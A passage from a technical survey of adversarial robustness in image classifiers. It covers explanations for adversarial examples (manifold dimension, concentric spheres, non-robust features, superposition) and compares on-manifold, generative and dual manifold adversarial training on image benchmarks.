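Salvatore and colleagues approached the problem from the classifier's side and measured how wide a range of images it accepts as a given class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random pixels and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting images with the nearest-neighbour method described earlier and with the participation ratio:

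$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3,072 if the variance is spread evenly over all the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 to 24 |
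| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Most of the accepted images look like noise to people. CLIP, which matches images with text, accepted as wide a range of images for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore's group argues that a region with so many dimensions fills the space of images and therefore passes close to every photograph. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, and their regions lay farther from random starting images. This explanation, unlike others, also implies that random samples from a class region should start to look like the class as the region shrinks towards the dimension of natural images. In one of the most robust networks, the samples for horse, dog and deer did look like their classes, which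 had the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

The correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes the weakness. The search begins at random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If the class region is nearby for any reason, the search stops almost where it began, and the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise. A short distance could therefore produce a high participation ratio. The strict dimension doesn't separate the networks either, because the set of images above a confidence threshold has the full 3,072 dimensions for any network whose output varies continuously, however robust the network is. The estimates are better read as measures of how widely that set spreads.

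### Errors on the manifold itself

A classifier can also be easy to fool on the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres, which have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, are the data manifold, and only the radial direction leads off it.

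One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack confined to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is geometric. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors are packed into a cap around one pole, a cap holding 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator and so comes close to most points. For an error rate $\mu$ on a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

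$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this gives 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate to about 2 in a million. On this data set, then, the only way to gain much robustness is to make far fewer ordinary errors.

The limit doesn't seem to be as tight for images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors on MNIST that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had its nearest errors at 1.3, so geometry would have allowed them to be about five times as far away. Adversarial training has also made image classifiers more robust without reducing their test error. The effect also depends on the manifold having many dimensions. The attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer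 than 100 dimensions, and estimates of the manifold dimension for natural images are mostly between 20 and 45, though these may be too low. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that key assumptions of such geometric explanations fail in practice, and concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone may not be enough.

### Patterns too faint for people to use

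Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. On this view, an attack adds faint evidence for the wrong class, and the classifier's response is reasonable because the same patterns do predict that class in ordinary photographs.

Their best-known experiment, which Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarize in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tests this directly. An attack alters a picture of a dog until a classifier identifies it as a cat, and the experimenter labels the altered picture "cat". A new network trained on pictures mislabelled this way classifies unaltered images correctly, which it can only have learned from the perturbations.

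Leftover weights can't explain that result. In the linear example, a perturbation of the unused coordinates follows the random signs of one classifier's starting weights. A second classifier could learn those signs, but they would be useless on clean data, where the unused coordinates are zero. Haldar's cluster offsets could explain the result, because they differ between clusters and are present in clean data. Subtle features such as the beak could explain it too. The experiment therefore excludes only explanations in which the attacked directions carry no information about the class. It doesn't show that attacks stay on the manifold, since an attack can exaggerate a natural pattern until no real photograph would contain it.

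### Interference between features

The superposition account locates the weakness in how a network stores information. A layer with $m$ dimensions can represent more than $m$ features if their directions $v_i$ are not all at right angles. The price is interference. When the network reads off feature $j$ from the activations $h$, it gets

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. On natural inputs few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each chosen so that its interference pushes the answer the same way.

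Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could recompute the correct label after each attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction calculated from the interference (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

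If this account is right, attacks built on one network should also fool another when the two arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data, which constrain how a network arranges its features. Attacks built on one network fooled another 5% of the time when the data were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced nearly identical arrangements.

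Evidence from realistic networks is less direct. In image classifiers whose last layer had 2 dimensions for 10 classes, interference predicted how an attack shifted the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Gorton and Lewis used an auxiliary network to split the activations of ResNet18, a common image classifier, into separate features. In ResNet18's last stage, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. They could not vary superposition in ResNet18 to test whether robustness changed, as they could in toy models. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

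Weight decay could help distinguish this account from the one based on leftover weights. If leftover weights are the problem, weight decay should make a classifier harder to fool by shrinking them. But Stevinson's group found that stronger weight decay reduced a network's representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6 and made attacks on it follow the interference pattern more closely, which suggests that weight decay may make the network easier to fool. They expect these attacks to leave the manifold, because natural data don't activate features in the combinations that best exploit interference.

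### What on-manifold training could correct

If the sphere result were the main explanation for images, on-manifold training would be a sensible remedy, because it searches for errors close to typical data. Under the other explanations, it should help much less. It doesn't change unused weights or close the gap in dimension. It spreads the training data along the manifold but not away from it, which in Haldar's convergence theory would, if anything, delay the learning of off-manifold features. Its images still contain faint predictive patterns, and they combine features only in natural ways, so training on them should do little to reduce interference. The near-zero robust accuracy of on-manifold training in the image experiments described later is therefore evidence against the sphere result as the main explanation for ordinary attacks on images.

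## Does on-manifold training improve accuracy on new images?

On-manifold training can substantially raise accuracy on new images when the classifier has few training images and the generator is good. On full data sets, the gains have been about two percentage points at most, and training on off-manifold perturbations has sometimes raised accuracy nearly as much.

### Letters, digits, clothes and faces

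Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on FONTS, EMNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. The CelebA task was to tell male from female faces in images reduced to 56 by 48 pixels. Stutz and colleagues used training sets of 250 to 40,000 images and, for each size, averaged the results of five networks with different random starting weights. In on-manifold training, half the images were clean and half came from 40 steps of the latent-code attack described earlier. The attack could use the true generator for FONTS but needed learned generators for the other data sets.

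Stutz and colleagues published the results mostly as graphs, with few exact figures. On-manifold training considerably reduced test error on FONTS, most of all when there were few training images. The benefit remained with a learned generator. The gain was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and it largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Norm-bounded adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

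The worse the generator, the smaller the gain, but the data sets also differ in difficulty, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the generator was responsible. Two tests on the same data sets give stronger evidence. With the single generator for all classes mentioned earlier, the gain on FONTS and EMNIST vanished. The gain returned on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST when the attacker searched over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations instead of using a learned generator. Random transformations of the same kinds helped less. The problem on Fashion-MNIST was therefore probably the generator, not the idea of training on plausible hard cases.

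The gains on small training sets may come partly from extra data used to train the generator. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, replicated this setup and describe the generator as trained on the full data set even when the classifier gets only part of it. A classifier trained on 250 digits could therefore benefit indirectly from many thousands of other labeled digits. The extra data can't be the whole explanation, because random changes to the latent code used the same generators and didn't help. The transformation results don't have this problem, since they require only a list of harmless changes.

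### Is on-manifold robustness the same as generalization?

Stutz and colleagues argue that "on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization", where generalization means accuracy on new data. They reason that an on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible image whose label hasn't changed, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error.

That much follows from the definition, but test error and on-manifold robustness are still different quantities:

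$$E_{\text{test}} = P\big[f(x) \neq y\big]$$

$$E_{\text{adv}}(\eta) = P\big[f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)) \neq y \;\text{ for some } \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta\big]$$

Test error is the chance that a random image is misclassified. The adversarial error is the chance that some change $\zeta$ to a random image's code $z$, within the limit $\eta$, produces a misclassified image on the manifold. With an exact decoder and unchanged labels, the adversarial error can't be smaller than the test error, because the attacker may choose $\zeta = 0$. If the classifier makes no errors anywhere on the manifold, both are zero. Otherwise the definitions don't determine how much they differ, since a few errors may lie close to many test images. In the curve and sphere experiments described earlier, attacks along the manifold found errors much more often than random testing did.

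As the number of training images grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The relationship was close on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute the looser relationship to generated images that are too unlike the classifier's real errors. They counted attacks only on images that the classifier had already labelled correctly, so the relationship doesn't come from counting the same mistakes twice. The relationship also held for several other network designs.

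But the shape of the relationship depended on the attack. It was roughly linear for an L2 version of PGD and curved for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which would not happen if the two quantities were identical. More training data could also reduce each of them separately. Training against on-manifold attacks lowered the test error, which is better evidence for a causal link. In their conclusion, Stutz and colleagues call the two "clearly related", which describes the evidence more accurately than "essentially" the same.

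The difference between average and worst-case error also suggests why the gain is largest with few images. The search finds errors in the large gaps left by a small training set, whereas a large set already covers most of what the test set contains. The search also looks for hard images however rare they are, so some of the training may go to cases that hardly affect average accuracy.

### From small grey pictures to photographs

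Yüksel and colleagues ran Stutz's published code on CIFAR-10 and found no benefit. With 5% of the training images and no other augmentation, on-manifold training reached 49.4% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for ordinary training. They used generator settings intended for CelebA, so better tuning might have helped.

Yüksel and colleagues suspected that Stutz's encoder and decoder were too inexact, since encoding an image and decoding it again gives only an approximation of the original, even before any attack. They instead used a normalizing flow, a generative model made of reversible steps, which recovers the original image exactly. Training on adversarial examples found by searching over the flow's code raised accuracy in the same test to 58.2%. With all the training images and the usual random crops and flips, this training raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%, while training on PGD examples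 with a limit of 0.03 lowered it to 86.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain again shrank as the training set grew from 600 to 50,000 images.

It is less clear that the flow kept images on the manifold. Its code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so every possible image has a code, including static. Only the limit on the code change keeps the result realistic. That limit seems to have worked. The altered pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance (a standard measure of similarity between sets of images, where lower is closer) of 3.65 from the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 23.61 for PGD examples, even though the flow's changes were about four times as large in pixels.

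Another of their results fits the manifold explanation poorly. Ordinary training on 5% of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, reached 81.2% accuracy. Adversarial search with a flow trained on SVHN raised this to 86.9%, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles raised it to 90.5%. If the gain depended on staying close to the manifold of house numbers, the SVHN flow should have done better, unless it was a poorer model.

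Poursaeed and colleagues used StyleGAN to make adversarial training images at much higher resolution, a method they call generative adversarial training. To keep out unrealistic images, they used only those that fooled the classifier within 10 steps. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, from 95.7% to 96.2% on celebrity faces, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. Segmentation and object detection improved by 1.2 points each. They don't report how much results varied across training runs, so any one of these gains might be partly chance, but all five tasks improved. Image quality also seems to matter, since training on adversarial examples from an older generator lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three data sets.

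### AdvProp and gains from off-manifold examples

Adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy even when they are not realistic images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained on clean images and ordinary PGD examples together, minimizing the sum of the two losses. Batch normalization rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current group of training images. These values differ between clean images and PGD examples, so computing them over a mixture gives values that suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, therefore keeps a separate set of normalization layers for each kind of image, shares all the other weights, and discards the adversarial set after training.

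On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 77.1%. Training on the same mixture of clean and adversarial images with shared normalization lowered it by 3.2 points. A much larger network, EfficientNet-B7, improved from 84.5% to 85.2% with AdvProp and reached 85.1% even with shared normalization. Small networks did better with weaker attacks. The smallest EfficientNet reached 77.6% when pixels could change by at most 1/255 and 77.1% when the limit was 4/255.

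AdvProp improved accuracy on clean images without a generator to keep its perturbations realistic, so staying on the manifold can't be necessary for such a gain. When Poursaeed and colleagues compared the methods on LSUN, AdvProp reached 89.4% on clean images and their own StyleGAN-based method reached 89.5%. However, AdvProp's need for separate normalization supports a weaker version of the manifold argument. Off-manifold images differ enough from real ones to disturb many networks, while the StyleGAN images improved accuracy without any change to the network.

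### Does the search add anything to random sampling?

Poursaeed and colleagues compared their classifiers with ones trained only on real images, so their gains could come from the extra StyleGAN images rather than the search for adversarial examples. Separating these effects requires a third classifier, trained on random outputs of the same generator.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) made this comparison with StyleGAN in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*. They kept the part of a face's code that controls coarse features such as pose, and replaced the part that controls fine style, such as colouring. One classifier trained on randomly chosen styles, and another on styles found by gradient search from five random starting points. Yüksel and colleagues also tried random and adversarial changes to their flow's code. The table gives percentage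 accuracy on clean test images. The CelebA rows are from Gowal and colleagues, and the others are from Yüksel and colleagues.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Random changes | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% of images, no other augmentation | 49.8 | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5%, with crops and flips | 64.1 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, all images, with crops and flips | 95.2 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
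| CIFAR-100, 10%, flow trained on CIFAR-10 | 36.4 | 42.3 | 45.0 |
| SVHN, 5%, flow trained on CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 90.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| CelebA, hardest of four attributes | 78.1 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

The search did better than random changes in every row, but by very different margins. On the full CIFAR-10 set, random changes alone gained 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the search, and on SVHN they gained nearly as much as the search. On CelebA they gave almost no improvement or reduced accuracy. The search also takes more computation, because it needs several passes through the generator for each image.

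Gowal and colleagues used coloured digits to trace one cause of the difference. They varied the share of red digits in StyleGAN's training data and tested a linear classifier on equal numbers of red, green and blue digits. When 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red, random sampling rarely produced the other colours, and the classifier reached 53.6% accuracy. The adversarial search found the green and blue digits because the classifier got them wrong, and accuracy was 85.0%. When the generator had seen all three colours equally often, random sampling gave higher accuracy, 88.6% against 85.1%, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. This suggests that the search is most useful when the generator can produce an important variation but rarely does. The mix of colours also changed between training and testing, so the digit test measures more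 than accuracy on new data from the same source.

Simpler augmentation without a generator is a strong competitor. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, which produces unrealistic images. With 5% of CIFAR-10, it still reached 73.4% accuracy, which beat random changes to the flow's code but did not beat the search. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, a learned set of transformations such as rotation and shear. AutoAugment gave the smallest EfficientNet a slightly larger gain (0.5 points against 0.3), while AdvProp gave EfficientNet-B7 a larger one (0.9 against 0.5).

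### Diffusion models as the source of hard images

Recent work applies the same idea to diffusion models, though not always with the goal of causing misclassification. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that the current classifier is unsure about, which avoids the waste of generating a large pool and keeping only the uncertain ones. The generated images differ mainly in colour early in training and in more varied ways later, as the classifier's weaknesses change. Targeting uncertainty is risky, however, because a classifier should be unsure about an image that is truly ambiguous.

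Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, attacked classifiers that tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures. The attack can't change the correct label, because anything that Stable Diffusion produces is "fake". It keeps the text prompt fixed and adjusts only the random noise from which the image starts. For each of 1,000 prompts, they found six starting points whose images the classifier took for real, often finding them within about 10 steps. After further training that included these 6,000 images, the detectors were considerably better at recognizing pictures from generators they had not trained on.

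This is a favourable case for on-manifold training, because the generator's outputs are the data that the detector must recognize. With a classifier of ordinary photographs, there is no guarantee that the generator's outputs resemble the images to be classified. The improvement was also on images from unfamiliar generators, which are a harder test than new images from the same source.

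## Does on-manifold training protect against other attacks on images?

On-manifold training alone gives almost no protection against ordinary pixel attacks. It helps against some smooth distortions, such as artificial fog, and combining it with norm-bounded training protects against more kinds of attack than either method alone. Most of the evidence comes from a single experiment. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained versions of one type of network on pixel perturbations, on-manifold perturbations or both, then tested each version against seven attacks that weren't used in training.

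### A copy of ImageNet on a known manifold

Lin and colleagues replaced real photographs with close copies from a manifold they knew exactly. They took 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained a StyleGAN generator on the training set. For each photograph $x_i$, they searched for the code whose generated picture looked most like it:

$$w_i = \arg\min_w \; \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(g(w), x_i\big) + \|g(w) - x_i\|_1$$

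Here $g$ is the generator, LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, and the last term adds up the differences in pixel values. The generated copies $g(w_i)$ make up On-Manifold ImageNet. They lose some fine detail, but each has a known code that reproduces it exactly, so encoding errors can't affect the results. Such errors may have spoiled some earlier experiments with learned generators.

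The manifold is exact for the copies but only approximate for photographs. One reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* objected that realistic-looking pictures don't prove that a generator models the space of photographs accurately. The size of the code gives this objection some support. Lin and colleagues used StyleGAN's extended code, which has 512 separate numbers for each of the generator's 14 style inputs at 256 by 256 pixels, or 7,168 in all. Estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension are below 50, so many changes to such a code may lead away from realistic pictures.

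### Training on both kinds of perturbation

The pixel attacker could change each value by up to 4/255, and the on-manifold attacker could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. Both took five PGD steps during training and 50 in the tests. Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) adds the two worst-case losses together:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < 4/255} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty < 0.02} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\zeta)),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

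The network was a ResNet-50, trained for 20 epochs. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the 7,200 test copies.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Norm-bounded | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| On-manifold, one-step attack | 80.8 | 0.03 | 20.2 |
| On-manifold, five-step attack | 78.1 | 0.25 | 27.5 |
| Both (DMAT) | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

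Each kind of training gives little protection against the other kind of attack. On-manifold training never shows the network an off-manifold image, and the pixel attack still succeeds nearly every time. Norm-bounded training helps only a little against on-manifold attacks. DMAT, which combines the two, keeps nearly all the pixel robustness and about three quarters of the on-manifold robustness. In Lin and colleagues' tests, DMAT classified 36.7% of images correctly under all of three pixel attacks, compared with 38.8% for norm-bounded training.

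On-manifold training also raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points, or 6.1 with the one-step attack. These gains are larger than those on the full data sets described earlier. Training with the exact manifold may be the reason, since the earlier gains were also largest on FONTS, where the true generator was available.

Even after five-step on-manifold training, the network withstood the on-manifold attack on only 27.5% of pictures. Some of the failures may not be real errors, because Lin and colleagues don't report having people check that the altered pictures kept their labels. A reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* also asked whether the attack might exploit odd behaviour in the generator that no classifier should be expected to withstand.

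### Fog, stripes and JPEG

The seven unseen attacks came from an existing test suite, and each searches for the most damaging version of one kind of change. The fog attack adds haze, the snow attack adds flakes, and the elastic attack smoothly bends the image. The Gabor attack adds striped noise, and the JPEG attack alters the frequency values that a JPEG file uses to store an image. The last two attacks change pixels directly, one within an L2 limit and the other within an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

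An ordinarily trained network scored below 2% against all of these attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy for the other networks. Its last two columns, from the supplement to *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, show DMAT's accuracy when the training attacker had a quarter of its usual pixel limit or a quarter of its usual code limit.

| Unseen attack | Norm-bounded | On-manifold | DMAT | DMAT, smaller pixel limit | DMAT, smaller code limit |
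|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 29.2 | 22.4 |
| Elastic | 50.3 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Snow | 46.4 | 28.4 | 51.2 | 35.4 | 46.2 |
| L1 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 29.7 | – | – |
| L2 | 42.0 | 5.9 | 51.4 | 32.3 | 43.9 |
| Gabor | 50.4 | 5.2 | 51.6 | 24.4 | 50.0 |
| JPEG | 10.2 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 2.7 | 13.8 |

On-manifold training alone protected about as well as norm-bounded training against fog and elastic distortion, but gave almost no protection against Gabor, JPEG and L2 attacks. Results with smaller perturbation limits in training confirm this grouping. Weakening the pixel attacker more than halved accuracy against Gabor noise but lowered accuracy against fog by only 2.6 points. Weakening the on-manifold attacker lowered accuracy by 9.4 points against fog and by less than 2 against Gabor or JPEG. Accuracy against snow, elastic and L2 attacks depended on the strength of both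 attackers.

The scale of the perturbations may explain this. Pixel attacks, Gabor noise and JPEG perturbations mostly change fine detail, while fog and elastic distortion change broad areas smoothly. Changing a latent code also tends to change the image smoothly. According to *Latent Transfer Attack*, working through the decoder of a diffusion model's autoencoder restricts perturbations to low-frequency changes that are coherent across the image.

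If this is right, on-manifold training can help even against attacks that leave the manifold. The fog attack is probably one of them, because few ImageNet photographs show a dog or a car behind thick artificial haze, and a StyleGAN trained on them would rarely produce such an image. But the attack's changes are smooth, like those used to train the network.

The L2 result is harder to explain. On-manifold training achieved only 5.9% alone but added 9.4 points to norm-bounded training. The L2 limit was 1,200 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A change of that size spread evenly over the image would shift each value by about 2.7 levels, within the 4 levels that norm-bounded training covered. But an L2 attacker can concentrate the change in one area and visibly alter a shape there. On-manifold training may help against such changes once norm-bounded training has made the model resistant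 to fine noise, though the experiment didn't test this.

### What norm-bounded training misses

Xiao and colleagues found the same separation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using other generators and networks. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Data set and training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, norm-bounded | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST, on-manifold | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
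| MNIST, both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, norm-bounded | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, on-manifold | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |

On-manifold training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%, but did not lower it on On-Manifold ImageNet. This may be because the generator reproduces CIFAR-10 images poorly. The "ImageNet" results that Xiao and colleagues also list are Lin's figures for On-Manifold ImageNet, so they aren't a replication.

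Their theory of the separation uses data that form two Gaussian clouds, one per class, with variance $\lambda_i$ along the $i$-th principal component. An attack stretches the clouds, and the classifier adapts to the stretched version. For data that lie exactly on a flat manifold, the variance along each manifold direction grows by these factors:

$$\text{pixel attack: } \; \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \sqrt{\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{L\lambda_i}} \qquad\quad \text{code attack: } \; \tfrac12 + \tfrac1L + \sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac1L}$$

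Here $L$ penalizes the size of the perturbation, so a larger $L$ means a weaker attack. With $L = 10$, a pixel attack stretches a direction of variance 10 by 2% and one of variance 0.01 by a factor of almost 14. The code attack stretches both by 19%, because the same change to the code moves the image further in directions where the data vary more. Norm-bounded training therefore concentrates on directions where the data hardly vary.

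The theorems limit only the average size of the perturbations, and real images are not Gaussian. But measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with the prediction. Adversarial images from the code attack had more variance than clean images along the ten widest directions, and those from the pixel attack had more along the narrowest. These measurements show which directions each attack changes, but not what the trained networks learned from the changes. They also fit the explanation based on scale, because photographs vary most in broad, smooth patterns of light and colour.

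A test with comparable L2 limits gave less clear results. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an attack confined to the 500 directions of greatest variance reduced accuracy to 12%, and one confined to the 500 of least variance reduced it to 22%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are also stronger against adversarially trained networks. But their figures for such a network are inconsistent, because attacks confined to 1,000 directions reduced accuracy to 58.7% and 66.4%, while the unrestricted attack, which could have made the same changes, reduced it only to 73.2%. Either the limits differed or the unrestricted search was too weak. Training on perturbations confined to the high-variance directions gave worse results than ordinary norm-bounded training.

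### Is it the manifold, or just more variety?

DMAT trains on two kinds of attack, while norm-bounded training uses one. A reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* asked whether the extra protection came from the manifold or from training on more kinds of attack, and suggested combining pixel attacks with rotations or with attacks under other norms as a control.

*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides a partial control by testing more methods on On-Manifold ImageNet. One of them, interpolated adversarial training, uses blends of pairs of images, both clean and pixel-altered, and needs no generator. It reached 27.1% against fog, a gain of 7.3 points over norm-bounded training, compared with 12.0 for DMAT. Against JPEG it gained 3.1 points compared with DMAT's 4.1, but against L2 attacks it gained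 only 1.3 compared with DMAT's 9.4. Much of the protection against fog therefore doesn't depend on the manifold, though the protection against L2 attacks may.

Chance could also account for some of the gains. Both groups of experiments included TRADES, a form of norm-bounded training that penalizes changes in the network's output when the image changes slightly. Lin and colleagues report 18.1% accuracy against fog for TRADES, and Lau and colleagues report 26.9% with apparently the same settings. Adding on-manifold perturbations to TRADES gave 30.6%, a gain of 12.5 points over the earlier figure but only 3.8 over the later one. The gain against L2 attacks depends less on which baseline is used. Accuracy was 55.1% with on-manifold perturbations, compared with 46.4% and 46.8% for TRADES alone.

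### Real photographs

Lin and colleagues also tested their networks on the original photographs from which the 7,200 test copies were made. DMAT's advantage over norm-bounded training was about the same as before: 13.0 points against fog, 8.7 against L2, 7.4 against elastic distortion, 4.7 against snow and 4.3 against JPEG. DMAT was 0.8 points worse against Gabor noise and 2.7 worse against the ordinary pixel attack. The L1 results are unusable because, for all four adversarially trained networks, they match the figures for the copies to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

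This comparison favours DMAT, because every network had trained on the StyleGAN copies. Norm-bounded training doesn't need a generator, so anyone using it in practice would train on the original photographs. Lau and colleagues made this fairer comparison on CIFAR-10. In the table, AutoAttack is a standard set of four strong attacks within the pixel limit used in training, and the last three columns show attacks not used in training.

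| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | 84.2 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 18.8 |
| DMAT | 82.8 | 34.1 | 56.7 | 38.4 | 28.6 |
| Joint attack through a flow | 82.8 | 47.5 | 59.7 | 28.8 | 22.7 |
| Interpolated, no generator | 86.5 | 41.3 | 59.1 | 31.2 | 23.0 |
| TRADES, no generator | 82.9 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 32.6 | 22.7 |

DMAT still gained about 10 points or more against each unseen attack, but it lost 10.6 points under AutoAttack. Lau and colleagues attribute both effects to the generator's inexact copies of the training images. If they are right, some of the gains come from training on distorted images rather than from staying on the manifold.

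Their own method avoids the copying problem by using a normalizing flow $G$. The attack changes the code and the pixels of the same image:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\zeta} \; L\Big(f\big(G(G^{-1}(x)+\zeta)+\delta\big),\, y\Big)$$

This improved on norm-bounded training against every attack in the table. Replacing the flow with a less exact generator reduced accuracy from 59.7% to 39.4% against elastic distortion and from 82.8% to 76.4% on unaltered images. Norm-bounded training with a larger pixel limit of 16/255 reached only 47.1% against elastic distortion, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 68.9%.

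But the two methods without a generator did almost as well. Against elastic distortion, interpolated training came within a point of training with the joint attack, and it was slightly better against JPEG and L2. Adding the joint attack to TRADES gained 3.9 points against elastic distortion, 1.5 against L2, 0.2 against AutoAttack and nothing against JPEG. On CIFAR-10, the generator therefore adds little to a strong form of norm-bounded training.

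Lau and colleagues suggest a future method that perturbs the classifier's own features instead of using a separate generator. A reversible network would turn the perturbed features back into an image. Without that last step, the method would be close to latent adversarial training, which a later section covers.

### The Robust Manifold Defense

An older experiment reported that on-manifold examples can greatly improve robustness to pixel attacks. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched for two generated images that look alike but receive different answers:

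$$\sup_{z,\,z'} \; L\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the pixel attack to be resisted, and $\eta$ is the greatest distance between a real image and the nearest generated one. The search doesn't require either image to resemble a training example, so it can find weaknesses that attacks on the training set miss.

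The limit $2\eta + 2\epsilon$ comes from the triangle inequality. A real image lies within $\eta$ of some generated image, and its altered version lies within $\eta + \epsilon$ of one, so the two generated images are at most $2\eta + 2\epsilon$ apart. Jalal and colleagues infer that a classifier that treats both images in every such pair alike will also resist attacks on real images. That doesn't follow for off-manifold attacks, because a classifier can be right on a generated image and wrong on an altered image close to it. In Stutz's FONTS test, ordinary adversarial examples nearly always projected back to the original image. Both images in the pair would then be the same, so the search would produce no errors to correct.

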